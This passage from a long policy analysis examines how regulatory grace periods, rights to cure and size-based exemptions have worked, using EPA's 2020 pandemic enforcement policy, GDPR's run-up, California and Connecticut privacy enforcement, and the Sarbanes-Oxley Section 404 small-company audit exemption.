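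The best evidence on how firms used the policy comes from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network that formed after the 2016 election because its members feared that the government would delete environmental data. *More Permission to Pollute*, by Nost, Breseman and colleagues, analysed the EPA's compliance database for March and April 2020. Only 325 facilities told the EPA that the pandemic had prevented them from filing their water pollution reports, but about 16,550 filed late or not at all. More than 350,000 reports were missing or late.

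Bodine said that 325 was about 0.6 percent of permitted facilities and that industry did not seem to have used the policy widely. The number is a poor measure of use because her memo let firms keep their explanations in their own files when reporting was impracticable, so a company could rely on the policy for months without being counted.

The 16,550 is also an imperfect measure, because firms often fail to file. Missing or late reports in those two months were more numerous than in two of the previous three years but less numerous than in the third, and some of the reports may have arrived later. The evidence on air pollution is clearer. Facilities carried out about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests than in the same months of 2019, a 40 percent drop, although testing had already declined since 2016.

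Meanwhile the number of reported violations of water pollution limits fell by 20 percent, from about 25,000 to 20,000. Part of the drop may be due to missing measurements, since a firm that does not measure its waste water cannot report that it broke the limit. Pollution may also have fallen because some plants had cut production. The database does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

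An example shows how much the missing tests matter. Suppose 100 plants have to test their emissions, 60 do so, and 6 of those fail. If the other 40 resemble the ones that tested, about 10 of the 100 plants are over the limit. But the true number could be anywhere from 6, if none of the 40 is over, to 46, if all of them are. Firms that expect a bad result have the most reason to skip the test, so the estimate of 10 is probably too low. Researchers need information about the 40 to narrow the range, because more statistical work on the 60 results cannot do so.

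Persico and Johnson relied on the government's network of air monitors, which measure the air over a county rather than the smoke from a particular plant. Some counties have no monitors. The researchers had to infer what plants did from county averages that also reflected traffic and weather, which is why the lockdowns are such a problem for their study. Direct measurements at the smokestack would have avoided most of this problem.

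Some of the lost monitoring data also cannot be recovered. A plant can run a missed annual smokestack test a few months late, though the result describes its emissions on the later date. Nobody can go back and sample the water that a factory discharged in April, and the EPA had said it would not generally ask firms to make up monthly monitoring. Bodine told reporters that missing reports would still be visible in the database and that firms would have to explain them, according to The Columbian's *EPA's pandemic policy on relaxed reporting ends Aug. 31*. Those explanations may help the agency decide whether to impose fines.

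### The inspector general's reviews

The EPA's inspector general warned in June 2020 that the policy put the agency's mission at greater risk, and the EPA called the comments uninformed. The full review, in November 2021, covered inspections and other checks by state and local agencies, which do about 98.5 percent of this work under the Clean Air Act. From April to June 2020, checks at the largest polluters were 16 percent below the average of earlier years, but from July to September they were 9 percent above it. Over the fiscal year, checks at all facilities fell by only 2.1 percent.

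Regulators thus caught up on much of what they had missed, but often without visiting the plants. On-site checks at large polluters fell by 25 percent, while full remote evaluations almost tripled. The EPA Office of Inspector General cautioned that remote checks may be less effective at finding violations. The office did not measure plant emissions, so its review can't be used to confirm or refute Persico and Johnson's findings.

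Differences between states might allow a better test. Checks at large polluters fell by more than 30 percent in Oregon, Vermont and Massachusetts but rose by more than 200 percent in North Carolina and New Mexico. The memo took effect in every state on the same date, but these differences would let researchers compare similar plants under weaker and stronger supervision. Researchers would still have to account for the possibility that states with fewer inspections may have had worse outbreaks.

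Later evidence indicates that gaps in monitoring may tempt firms to pollute more. In September 2025 the EPA's inspector general examined air monitors that run only on certain days, on a schedule the agency published online. *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the air was worse at nearly 36 percent of these sites when the monitor was off. Firms may have timed their emissions to the schedule, though the pattern does not identify which firms did so.

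In 2020, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other environmental groups asked the EPA for an emergency rule requiring firms that used the policy to give written notice. The notices would have shown the groups which plants had stopped monitoring. The groups sued when the agency did not respond. In July a federal judge ruled that they had no right to sue because they had not shown that the lack of a response harmed them.

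## Privacy law: Europe's two-year run-up and American rights to cure

In 2020 the EPA relied on firms' own reports, and it could no longer track much of their pollution when the reports stopped. Privacy law is easier to study from outside, because anyone who visits a website can save its privacy policy and record which tracking companies it contacts. Researchers collected this data before and after May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply after a two-year grace period. Firms met the deadline for duties visible on a web page. Tracking also fell, but much of that drop soon reversed. Several American states added a cure period to their privacy laws, and most of the evidence on how it worked comes from the officials who sent the violation notices.

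### Two years to prepare

The EU adopted the GDPR in spring 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. The law covers firms anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. It treats online identifiers as personal data, including those in cookies, the small files that let a website or its partners recognise a visitor's browser. Firms need a legal ground for using such data, and regulators say that tracking should normally require the visitor's consent. Firms must also collect no more data than they need and explain in plain language what they do with it. Regulators can fine a firm up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

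The GDPR's duties started on the same date for every firm, and the EU did not move that date. Some were familiar, since a 1995 directive already required firms to tell people who was using their data and why. A firm that began preparing in 2016 had two years and little reason to expect an extension.

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, studied the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, or 6,759 sites in all. They scanned the sites twelve times between December 2017 and October 2018 and used archived copies for earlier years. Half of the websites updated their privacy policies in the month before the deadline. More than 60 percent had not changed their policies in 2016 or 2017, and 15 percent had not updated them since the EU adopted the law. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 revised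 them in the month after the deadline.

Late changes to privacy policies do not prove that firms procrastinated. A careful firm first finds out what data it holds and renegotiates contracts with its suppliers, which would not show on its website, and rewrites the public policy last. The figures for 2016 and 2017 also rest on archived policies from only about 800 sites a year. But a German study of 75,683 firms likewise found that privacy policies did not change around the law's adoption in 2016 and changed suddenly when it began to apply.

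The deadline led more websites to post privacy policies and cookie notices. The share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 percent in January 2018 to 84.5 percent after the deadline, and the share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1 to 62.1 percent. Each share then rose by only about one percentage point between June and November. Of the 1,281 sites that had no policy in January, 931 still had none at the end of May.

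Tracking hardly changed in this sample. The average site used about 3.5 tracking services in January, and Degeling and colleagues found no significant difference in June. However, 146 sites stopped using trackers. Only 37 began asking for explicit consent before tracking, although under EU guidelines valid consent had to come first.

### The fall in tracking and the rebound

Other researchers measured closer to the deadline and found a sharp drop in tracking. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France. They recorded each site's *vendors*, the outside companies that supply advertising, audience measurement, video hosting or social media buttons, and often receive visitors' identifiers. A week after the deadline, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors,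 and three-quarters of the drop came within two days of it.

The market also became more concentrated, meaning that a larger share of the business went to the biggest vendors.

| | One week after the deadline | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
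| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites that cut vendors tended to keep Google and Facebook and drop smaller companies. They may have thought large vendors offered better products or were less likely to get them into legal trouble. Consent notices do not seem to explain the pattern, because concentration rose just as much among sites that did not ask for consent. Smaller vendors therefore lost business whether or not they had prepared well. Exempting them because of their size might not have helped, because websites would still have worried about their own liability.

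The threat of a fine seems to have mattered at first. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site with 5 percent of its audience in Europe gains little from tracking those visitors but risks a fine based on all its revenue.

The researchers are cautious about the rebound. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so a return to the level of May 2018 doesn't mean that the law had stopped working. If vendor use would otherwise have grown by 10 percent by the end of the year, a site back at its old level would still have about 9 percent fewer vendors than without the law. They had no clean comparison group to show how much growth to expect, so they put more weight on the first week. The estimates for that week are the same in the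 published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024), a later study, does use a comparison group. It compares online publishers affected by the law with unaffected ones up to the end of 2019. The average number of trackers rose in both groups, from 16.6 to 22.8 among affected publishers and from 9.3 to 19.4 among the others. A difference-in-differences calculation suggests that the law left affected publishers with about four fewer trackers than they would otherwise have had. But the unaffected publishers started with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up, in which case that estimate is too high.

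The law also affected what vendors did with the data. Companies that track people often match their separate identifiers for the same person, a practice called cookie syncing. *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018) reports that companies had about half as many syncing links with each other after the deadline as in the days before it. The number was already falling, but it fell clearly faster around 25 May. The count does not measure how much data passed through each link, so the drop could partly mean that fewer companies handled more of the sharing.

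Weak enforcement may be one reason websites relaxed. EU regulators repeatedly criticised the online tracking industry but issued no significant fines until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. By then two and a half years had passed, and websites had settled on their own interpretation of compliance. Most of those that asked for consent offered an "OK" button and hid the option to refuse behind "More Options".

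An older EU rule had required consent for cookies since 2009, and *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) summarises a four-year study of how websites responded. Of the sites studied, 49 percent placed cookies before receiving consent. The share breaking the rule stayed the same throughout the study despite the extra time, presumably because little happened to sites that ignored the rule.

Website traffic also responded more to enforcement than to the deadline. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries. Weekly visits were 4.9 percent lower three months after the deadline and 10 percent lower after 18 months, and the losses grew with enforcement. The smallest websites lost the most despite having the same two years to prepare. Nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors.

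### Whether better-funded regulators get more compliance

The GDPR left enforcement to national authorities, and 21 of 30 told the EU's central privacy board in a survey that they did not have enough staff, money and technical resources. Each of Germany's 16 states has its own authority for firms based there. These authorities enforce the same law, but their 2018 budgets ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm, which makes Germany a good place to study the effect of a regulator's resources.

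*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) uses 585,329 privacy policies that German firms posted between 2014 and 2021 to study two duties. Firms must disclose certain facts, such as their legal ground for using data and a person's right to have it erased, and they must do so in clear and plain language. An official can check disclosure against a list but has to judge whether the text is readable.

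Their model predicts that firms will neglect the duty that is harder to check. Suppose a firm gains 100 from a privacy policy, minus 30 for each duty it meets, but ends up with nothing if the regulator objects. A firm that has made the required disclosures keeps 40 if it also makes the text readable. If it doesn't, it keeps 70 unless an official objects. Suppose an official who checks an unreadable policy notices the problem 60 percent of the time. If officials check every policy, neglect is worth 28 on average, so the firm rewrites its text. If they can check only half, neglect is worth 49 and the text stays unreadable.

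The data fit the first part of this well. After the deadline, policies covered at least 50 percent more topics and contained at least 80 percent more of the required kind of information. Readability barely changed, falling by about 4 percent on a standard German score and improving by 0.4 percent on another measure. Small firms responded as well as large ones on disclosure, which matters because about 62 percent of the firms had fewer than ten employees. Large firms did better on readability.

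The evidence on budgets is much weaker. The standard score fell less where the authority had more money per firm, but the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose test. The effect is also small, since even the gap between the poorest and the richest authority would reduce the 4 percent decline by less than one percentage point. Neither the second readability measure nor disclosure is significantly linked to budgets. Before the GDPR applied, policies were slightly less readable where budgets were larger, and the later difference only partly offsets this. In a related chapter, Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2024), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, describe firms under better-funded regulators as complying more strongly with the readability rule. This is right about the direction of the estimate but gives little idea of its size.

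The pattern is clearer across industries. The researchers used British enforcement records to identify the industries that privacy regulators had pursued most before 2018. In those industries the standard score fell by 3.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent in industries with no such history. Firms seem to respond to their own chance of attracting attention, which depends only partly on a regulator's budget.

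In the model of waiting, *q* is the chance of an extension, which was close to zero for the GDPR. But a firm that does nothing also saves its money if the deadline holds and nobody checks, so *q* should include the chance of no enforcement too. Websites acted by May 2018, before they could know how strict regulators would be, and many added vendors again over the following months as no fines came. After the soft start for American truckers, by contrast, a roadside inspector could order them off the road the same day.

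The smaller German result doesn't show that money alone would have fixed this. An authority with more staff will probably check more, but the authorities also chose which breaches to pursue and when. A legislator who grants a long run-up would do well to fund the enforcer during it, so that the first cases come soon after the run-up ends.

### California's 30 days

Delaying a privacy law postpones firms' duties, so people gain no new right to see or delete their data until the law applies. With a cure period, the duties apply from the first day. A firm that refuses a customer's deletion request breaks the law, though it can still avoid the penalty by fixing the violation. Some AI statutes have since adopted cure periods.

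California gave firms both a delay before enforcement and a right to cure. Its Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020, but the attorney general could not enforce it until 1 July. After that, a firm that received a notice had 30 days to fix the problem. *CCPA Update* (Hutnik and Schneider, 2021) lists penalties for failing to do so of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional.

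In July 2021 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the results of the first year. According to Duball's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*, 75 percent of the firms that received a notice had changed their practices within 30 days. The other 25 percent were still within their 30 days or under investigation. Bonta's office also published about 30 examples, without naming the companies, in which businesses ranging from dating services to grocery shops and car dealers had cured their violations and paid nothing.

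The 75 percent figure is hard to judge without knowing how many notices the office had sent. Duball quotes Bonta as describing the number as "quite a few". If all 30 examples were cured cases, the office had sent at least 40 notices, but the real number could have been several times higher. The attorney general's staff also decided for themselves what counted as a cure.

The first public penalty came in August 2022. The California Attorney General alleged that the cosmetics retailer Sephora let other companies track its online shoppers in exchange for services such as better-targeted advertising. The office said this was a sale of personal data under California law, and that Sephora had failed to disclose it and had ignored a browser signal telling websites not to sell the visitor's data. Sephora did not fix the problems within 30 days and paid $1.2 million to settle. The case came out of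 a sweep in which the office had sent more than 100 notices, according to Byte Back (2022), a law firm's privacy blog. The sweep led to one public penalty, which suggests that most recipients either complied or persuaded the office to drop the matter.

The right to cure under California's privacy law ended on 1 January 2023. Attorney General Bonta had complained that it let businesses avoid liability by fixing violations "after they are caught". Under a later law, the attorney general can still offer a cure period at his discretion, according to Dechert's *It's a Wrap*. A firm can ask for time to fix an honest mistake, but it can no longer count on getting it if it has done nothing to comply. Penalties have continued, including $1.4 million from the games company Jam City, announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $1.4 Million Settlement with Mobile App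 Gaming Company* (2025).

### Connecticut's cure notices

Connecticut has a more detailed record because its attorney general had to report to the legislature on the notices his office sent. The state's privacy law took effect on 1 July 2023, more than a year after the governor signed it. Until the end of 2024, if the attorney general thought a firm could fix a violation, he had to give it 60 days to do so before suing. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each wilful violation.

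By early 2024 the Connecticut Attorney General's office had sent more than a dozen notices, ten of them about privacy policies with problems such as missing rights and broken links. In its *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024), the office described the responses as positive but said it was difficult to know how many companies had fully cured their violations. Several had made only partial fixes, and every case had needed further letters. These results qualify California's 75 percent, because a firm can change its practices within the deadline without meeting all its duties.

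The Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) covers the following year. The office had sent more than two dozen notices about privacy policies in three sweeps, and nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply. Some made substantial changes. After receiving a notice, one telehealth company redesigned how it asked for consent to use health data and carried out a formal risk assessment. But officials also kept finding policies that companies had not updated for years.

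In November 2023 the Connecticut Attorney General's office told TicketNetwork, a ticket seller, that its privacy notice was "inordinately unreadable", omitted key rights and offered tools that did not work. The 60-day cure period ended in January 2024, but the company did not fix the problems until December. It paid $85,000 and agreed to review its notice every year, according to the office's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). This was the first settlement under the law, about two years after the law took effect.

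The office could not have sued every company it wrote to. Its privacy team had grown from four lawyers to six for the new law, and it received $250,000 to prepare, but it struggled to hire a technical expert because no state job category fit the role. The same team reviews every data breach that companies report to the state, about 1,900 in 2024. A letter that prompts a company to rewrite its policy takes far less time than a lawsuit, so a cure period can help a small authority reach more firms.

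A right to cure works less well when the harm goes beyond a missing link or a badly written page. Connecticut added protections for children's data in October 2024. In the first year, the attorney general's office sent only two violation notices under them and mostly asked companies for information, because the problems were complex and not "easily fixed". A company can repair its opt-out button in a month, but it cannot retrieve data it has already sold or undo the time a child has spent on an app designed to be hard to put down.

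### Whether a cure period rewards waiting

The main objection to rights to cure is that a firm has no reason to comply until it receives a notice. Suppose compliance costs $50,000 a year, the chance of a notice in any year is 10 percent, and the penalty is $1 million. Without a right to cure, ignoring the law costs $100,000 a year on average, so the firm complies. With one, the firm saves $50,000 every year until it gets a notice from the attorney general, then complies and pays no penalty. Raising the penalty to $10 million makes no difference as long as the firm is sure it can fix the problem in time.

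If a firm thinks it has a one-in-five chance of missing the cure deadline, its expected penalty is $20,000 a year, still below the cost of compliance in this example. If the full penalty were $3 million, the expected penalty would be $60,000 a year and the firm would comply. Cure periods therefore give firms the most reason to wait when a breach is quick to repair. Simple breaches such as an outdated policy are probably the most common, and Connecticut found many of them.

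In 2021, Bonta's office released an online tool that California consumers can use to report missing opt-out links. According to Dechert, the tool drafts a notice of the alleged breach that the consumer can send to the company. This makes it more likely that someone will challenge a firm, at little cost to the state, but a firm that then receives an official notice can still fix the breach without penalty.

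High cure rates do not answer the objection, because the attorney general would report them whether firms had made honest mistakes or had waited for a letter and then fixed the problem quickly. The share of firms that comply without any letter would be more useful. Connecticut found policies that were years out of date, which suggests that this share was not very high, but officials were looking for bad policies and did not take a random sample.

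California and Connecticut have since let the right to cure expire, and Colorado ended its 60-day version at the start of 2025. Virginia and Texas wrote a 30-day right into their laws with no end date, and Iowa did the same with 90 days. A right that expires is close to a grace period because it protects firms while they learn what a new law requires, whereas a permanent right also protects a company that opens ten years later and never reads the law. Virginia and Texas do require the firm to state in writing that it has fixed the violation, and a false statement exposes it to a lawsuit.

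Comparing compliance between states with a permanent right to cure and states without one would probably understate any difference, because many companies run one website and one privacy policy for the whole country. A firm that fixes its policy because California no longer lets it correct violations without penalty will usually fix it for Texans too. The permanent right does the most damage where a firm does business only in states that grant it, and those firms are often small and local.

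### Firms below the threshold

Many small firms never need a cure period because the law does not cover them. Connecticut's act originally applied to a company that handled the personal data of at least 100,000 residents in a year, or of 25,000 if it earned more than a quarter of its revenue from selling data. The state has about 3.6 million people, so a company could hold data on one resident in forty and have no duties under the act. The Connecticut Attorney General objected that these thresholds came from the laws of much larger states.

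He also objected to using a head count to decide whether the law covers companies that hold the most sensitive data. One of his early notices went to the maker of an anonymous messaging app for teenagers, and he argued that the law should not wait until a company has collected data from tens of thousands of minors. The legislature had accepted this reasoning for health data in 2023, when it applied its health data rules to firms of every size. From July 2026 it lowered the general threshold to 35,000 residents and removed it for companies that sell any personal data or process any sensitive data. Although the number of records a firm holds is a reasonable guide to how many people a leak could hurt, it is a poor guide to how badly each of them could be hurt.

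Exempting whole kinds of organisation, such as charities and hospitals, also leaves gaps. Of the almost 70 complaints that Connecticut received under the law in 2025, 22 involved organisations or data that were potentially exempt. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2026), State Senator James Maroney said that too many residents' requests fell under an exemption.

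The GDPR has no general size threshold, so a shop with two employees must respect the same rights as a bank. Its main concession to smaller organisations is that those with fewer than 250 employees need not keep detailed records of how they use personal data, unless the use is regular, risky or involves sensitive information. Almost every firm with a payroll or a customer list uses data regularly, so the exemption helps few of them. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend it to organisations with fewer than 750 employees and to require records from them only where the use of data is likely to pose a high risk. Duties towards customers would stay the same for firms of every size.

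## The US audit exemption for small public companies

The European Commission's 2025 proposal would widen an existing exemption for small organisations. The United States has been widening an exemption from one kind of audit for more than twenty years. It began as a few months of extra time for small public companies, and Congress made it permanent in 2010. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, proposed extending it to about four-fifths of them.

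### What Section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals had led to several corporate bankruptcies. Section 404 covers *internal controls*, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. For example, a company may forbid the employee who approves a payment from also recording it in the books. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine and report on that assessment, which the law calls *attestation*. The auditor already checks the accounts, but attestation also covers the procedures that produce them, so it may reveal a weakness before a false figure reaches investors.

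The SEC decided when companies had to start complying with Section 404 by using a threshold it had set in September 2002 for annual and quarterly report deadlines. The threshold is based on *public float*, the market value of a company's shares excluding those held by managers, directors and large shareholders with influence over the company. Companies with a float of at least $75 million had to file their reports faster, and from 2003 they also had to comply with Section 404 sooner.

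Public float indicates fairly well how much outside investors could lose, but not how likely they are to lose it. Small companies tend to have less clearly defined controls and fewer staff to divide duties among, so the float threshold gave extra time to the companies most likely to have weak controls.

### Seven years of postponement

The SEC's latest proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), reviews this history. The table shows the dates for companies below $75 million.

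| Decision | Financial years covered, by closing date |
|---|---|
| SEC's original proposal | From 15 September 2003 |
| May 2003 | From 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | From 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | From 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | From 15 July 2007 |
| 2006 | From 15 December 2007 for managers, a year later for auditors |
| June 2008 and October 2009 | Auditor's part postponed twice more |
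| 2010, by Congress | Auditor's part waived permanently |

Larger companies received one further extension of five months after May 2003, and began to comply in November 2004.

The early delays were reasonable because neither the Act nor the SEC's rule explained how to assess internal controls. A standard for auditors appeared in March 2004, and managers had to use it too because they had no guidance of their own until 2007. A new auditing standard then made the work cheaper, and SEC staff later found that costs had fallen significantly. The SEC still postponed the auditor's part of the assessment in 2008 and again in 2009, when the case for waiting was weaker than in 2003.

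Small companies had little reason to prepare. In 2006 the SEC wrote that the dates "could be further postponed". Small companies' share prices had risen when the SEC announced earlier extensions, which suggests that investors welcomed the savings and perhaps expected more. In the model of waiting, each extension gave companies a reason to raise their estimate of *q*, the chance of another extension, and the SEC did extend the dates again.

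### How companies stayed below $75 million

A company just under the line could avoid Section 404 by not growing past it. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies did this. The detailed figures come from their 2008 working paper of the same title. They compared companies below the line with companies above it whose total market value was $150 million or less. The line had little influence on the companies above it because, until December 2005, a company that had crossed it could return only if its float and its revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years.

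The study used difference-in-differences to compare June 2003 to December 2005 with a period before the Act, January 1999 to September 2001. The sample had 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year. Relative to the comparison group, companies below the exemption threshold became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below it a year later.

Companies nearest the exemption threshold changed their behaviour most. Those with a public float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3 percent of total assets relative to smaller companies below the threshold. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4 percent. Small companies below the threshold became 1.9 percentage points more likely to pay dividends or buy back shares, and those near it became a further 3.2 points more likely. These changes are large, because only 9.8 percent of the sample made such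 payments in a year.

Some companies also seem to have tried to hold down their share price to stay exempt. The SEC measured float once a year, on the last business day of the second financial quarter, so a lower share price that day could keep a company below the threshold. Gao and colleagues studied press releases from 175 company-quarters. At companies below the threshold, the share of bad news in the second quarter rose by 28.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The average share of bad news across the sample was about 22 percent. These companies were also less likely to report higher earnings in that quarter, and their earnings tended to recover in the next.

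Managers who kept their companies small to avoid Section 404 may have wanted to spare shareholders the cost of compliance, or may have disliked controls that limited their own freedom. Gao and colleagues found no evidence that companies stayed small to protect insiders' private benefits, but *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that avoidance was more likely where the chief executive had more power. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers can only infer motives from indirect measures of how a company is run.

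### What the bunching implies about costs

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. They reason that a company will shrink its float to avoid a rule only if shrinking costs less than complying. In their model, a company shrinks by replacing shares with debt, and the cost is the harm from having too much debt. If *z* is the float in millions of dollars that the company would otherwise choose, and its other financial ratios stay the same, the cost of shrinking to $75 million is proportional to

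(z − 75)² / z.

They estimated from the pattern of bunching that a company with a natural float of about $95 million would be indifferent between shrinking and complying. Shrinking would cost this company about $122,000 a year, so they put the rules' annual cost at the same amount. By the same formula, a company with a natural float of $85 million would shrink, because that would cost it only about $36,000 a year, while a company at $110 million would comply, because shrinking would cost it about $340,000 a year.

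The $122,000 is net of any benefit the company itself gets from compliance, such as cheaper capital, but it leaves out benefits to the wider public. It also includes the cost of the faster reporting deadlines, which began at the same threshold. In surveys, companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for Section 404 alone. Ewens and colleagues note that companies seeking relief have a reason to overstate their costs, though the surveyed companies were also somewhat larger.

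Unlike Gao and colleagues, Ewens and colleagues found no significant fall in investment among companies that stayed below the line. Those companies borrowed more and paid out more cash, but their operations did not change. The results probably differ because the two studies compared different companies. Gao and colleagues compared companies near the line with much smaller ones, and their earlier period included the end of the dot-com boom. If investment in the two groups recovered differently from the crash, the gap would appear as an effect of the line. Ewens and colleagues compared companies just below the line with those just above it, which are more alike, but their sample was smaller. Some of their estimates also point to lower investment without reaching statistical significance, so a small cut remains possible.

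Other evidence supports the idea that companies turned to debt. Weber and Yang studied companies that raised outside money, as summarised in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*. After the Act, companies below the threshold became 19.1 percent less likely to issue shares rather than debt, relative to a comparison group. Borrowing let them keep investing, but small companies already had more debt and a higher risk of bankruptcy. A rule meant to protect shareholders may therefore have made some of these companies more fragile.

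Fairly few companies did this. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) uses float figures from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. From 2003 onwards, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 expected without the line. Almost all the bunching occurred between 2003 and 2009.

The incentive to stay below the $75 million line was strongest before 2008, even though the exemption did not become permanent until 2010. Until December 2007, a company below the line avoided both parts of Section 404. After that it avoided only the auditor's part, which had become cheaper. From 2012, many newly listed companies did not need the auditor's report even above the line. Ewens and colleagues measured bunching at $75 million only for 2003 to 2007, so their estimate is not a good guide to the cost today.

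### What small companies saved and what investors lost

Another way to measure the cost is a *regression discontinuity* study, which compares companies just above a threshold with those just below it. These companies should be nearly alike, so any sharp difference between them is probably due to the rule. Bunching undermines this method because companies that chose to stay below the line may differ from those that crossed it. In *The effect of SOX section 404*, Iliev (2010) dealt with this by predicting each company's 2004 float from its 2002 float, which dated from before anyone could have adjusted it to avoid Section 404.

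Section 404 raised audit fees by 98 percent in a sample of 301 companies, or about $132,000 a year for a company near the exemption threshold. Companies that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, which benefits investors, but on balance compliance lowered the market value of small companies. These results come from the first year, when auditors were scarce and guidance was limited, so they probably show the cost at its highest.

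*Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* examined whether accounts became less reliable without the auditor's check. It used difference-in-differences to compare the quality of financial reports at companies with and without the check. The main measures were signs that managers had adjusted earnings and the quality of *accruals*, the parts of reported profit that rest on estimates and timing instead of cash received or paid. Quality fell significantly at the small companies that the rule did not yet cover, but not at the companies that had to comply. The result was the same when the comparison included only the smaller complying companies.

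The study concludes that Congress may have made the exemption permanent too early, but the study did not weigh the loss of reporting quality against the cost of audits. The lack of an audit may also not explain the whole decline, because some companies near the exemption threshold were lowering their reported earnings to stay below it, which would look like poor reporting quality.

The rule may also have harmed small companies' accounts by taking up their auditors' time. Bei Dong, Stefanie Tate and Le Emily Xu studied audit offices in the period when larger companies first had to comply. Xu explains in *Costs All Around* that offices with too few staff to meet demand made choices that could favour one client over another, with unexpected costs for the small companies that did not yet have to comply. If so, part of the gap in reporting quality came from the burden on larger companies' auditors,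 and the exemption alone could not have prevented it. Giving all companies more time, or training more auditors, might have helped more.

Iliev's finding that small companies lost market value is consistent with the evidence that audits improve reports. The company pays for the audit, so its current shareholders bear the full cost, but some of the benefits go to future shareholders and to investors in other companies, who can trust published accounts a little more.

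### From temporary relief to permanent exemption

Congress ended the postponements in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, a law that mostly tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The act permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's part of Section 404, though managers still had to publish their own assessment. About 60 percent of companies that reported to the SEC qualified for the exemption.

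The exemption covers any company that is neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer", terms that the SEC defines. The statute does not specify the $75 million figure, so the SEC can exempt more companies by changing its definitions, without a new vote in Congress.

Dodd-Frank also required the SEC to study how to reduce the burden on companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. In 2011 the SEC's staff recommended keeping the audit requirement for these companies. The staff found strong evidence that the auditor's work made companies' reports more reliable, and noted that costs had already fallen.

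Congress and the SEC expanded the exemption anyway. In 2012 Congress excused most newly listed companies from the auditor's report for up to five years, as long as their annual revenue was under $1 billion and their float under $700 million. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with revenue under $100 million and a float below $700 million. It repeated the argument about fixed costs, but added that companies with little revenue may be less prone to certain accounting errors, such as recording revenue at the wrong time. This was a better reason for an exemption than size alone because it concerned the risk of errors.

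### The $2 billion proposal of 2026

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the auditor's report only from "large accelerated filers", and to raise the threshold for that category from $700 million to $2 billion. A company would also have to report to the SEC for 60 months, instead of 12, before entering the category. The proposal would abolish the middle category of companies, which must currently have the audit.

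The SEC's proposed amendments would newly exempt 26.7 percent of all registered companies from attestation, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026). *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (Perry, Walsh and Zepralka, 2026) puts this at about 60 percent of the companies that now need attestation. Exempt companies could also publish less about executive pay and business risks.

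The SEC argues that the audit costs smaller companies too much relative to their size, and that more companies will go public and stay public if costs fall. Investors would then have more companies to choose from, with more information than private companies provide. Managers would still have to assess their controls, and auditors would still have to understand those controls to check the accounts. Companies could still choose to buy the extra audit. About 81 percent of public companies would fall below the new threshold, but they account for only 6.5 percent of total float. The SEC accepts that the change would probably make managers' assessments and financial statements less reliable.

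The claim about new listings is the weakest part of this case. Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 private companies with venture capital backing and estimated that, without Sarbanes-Oxley, their average chance of going public in a given year after 2000 would have been 0.96 percent instead of 0.95 percent. Without any of the rules they studied, it would have been 1.4 percent, and they estimated that these rules together explain 7.4 percent of the decline in listings from pre-2000 levels. Many of these companies were small enough to be exempt already, so the figures may understate the effect on larger ones. The published version, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), still concluded that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of public companies.

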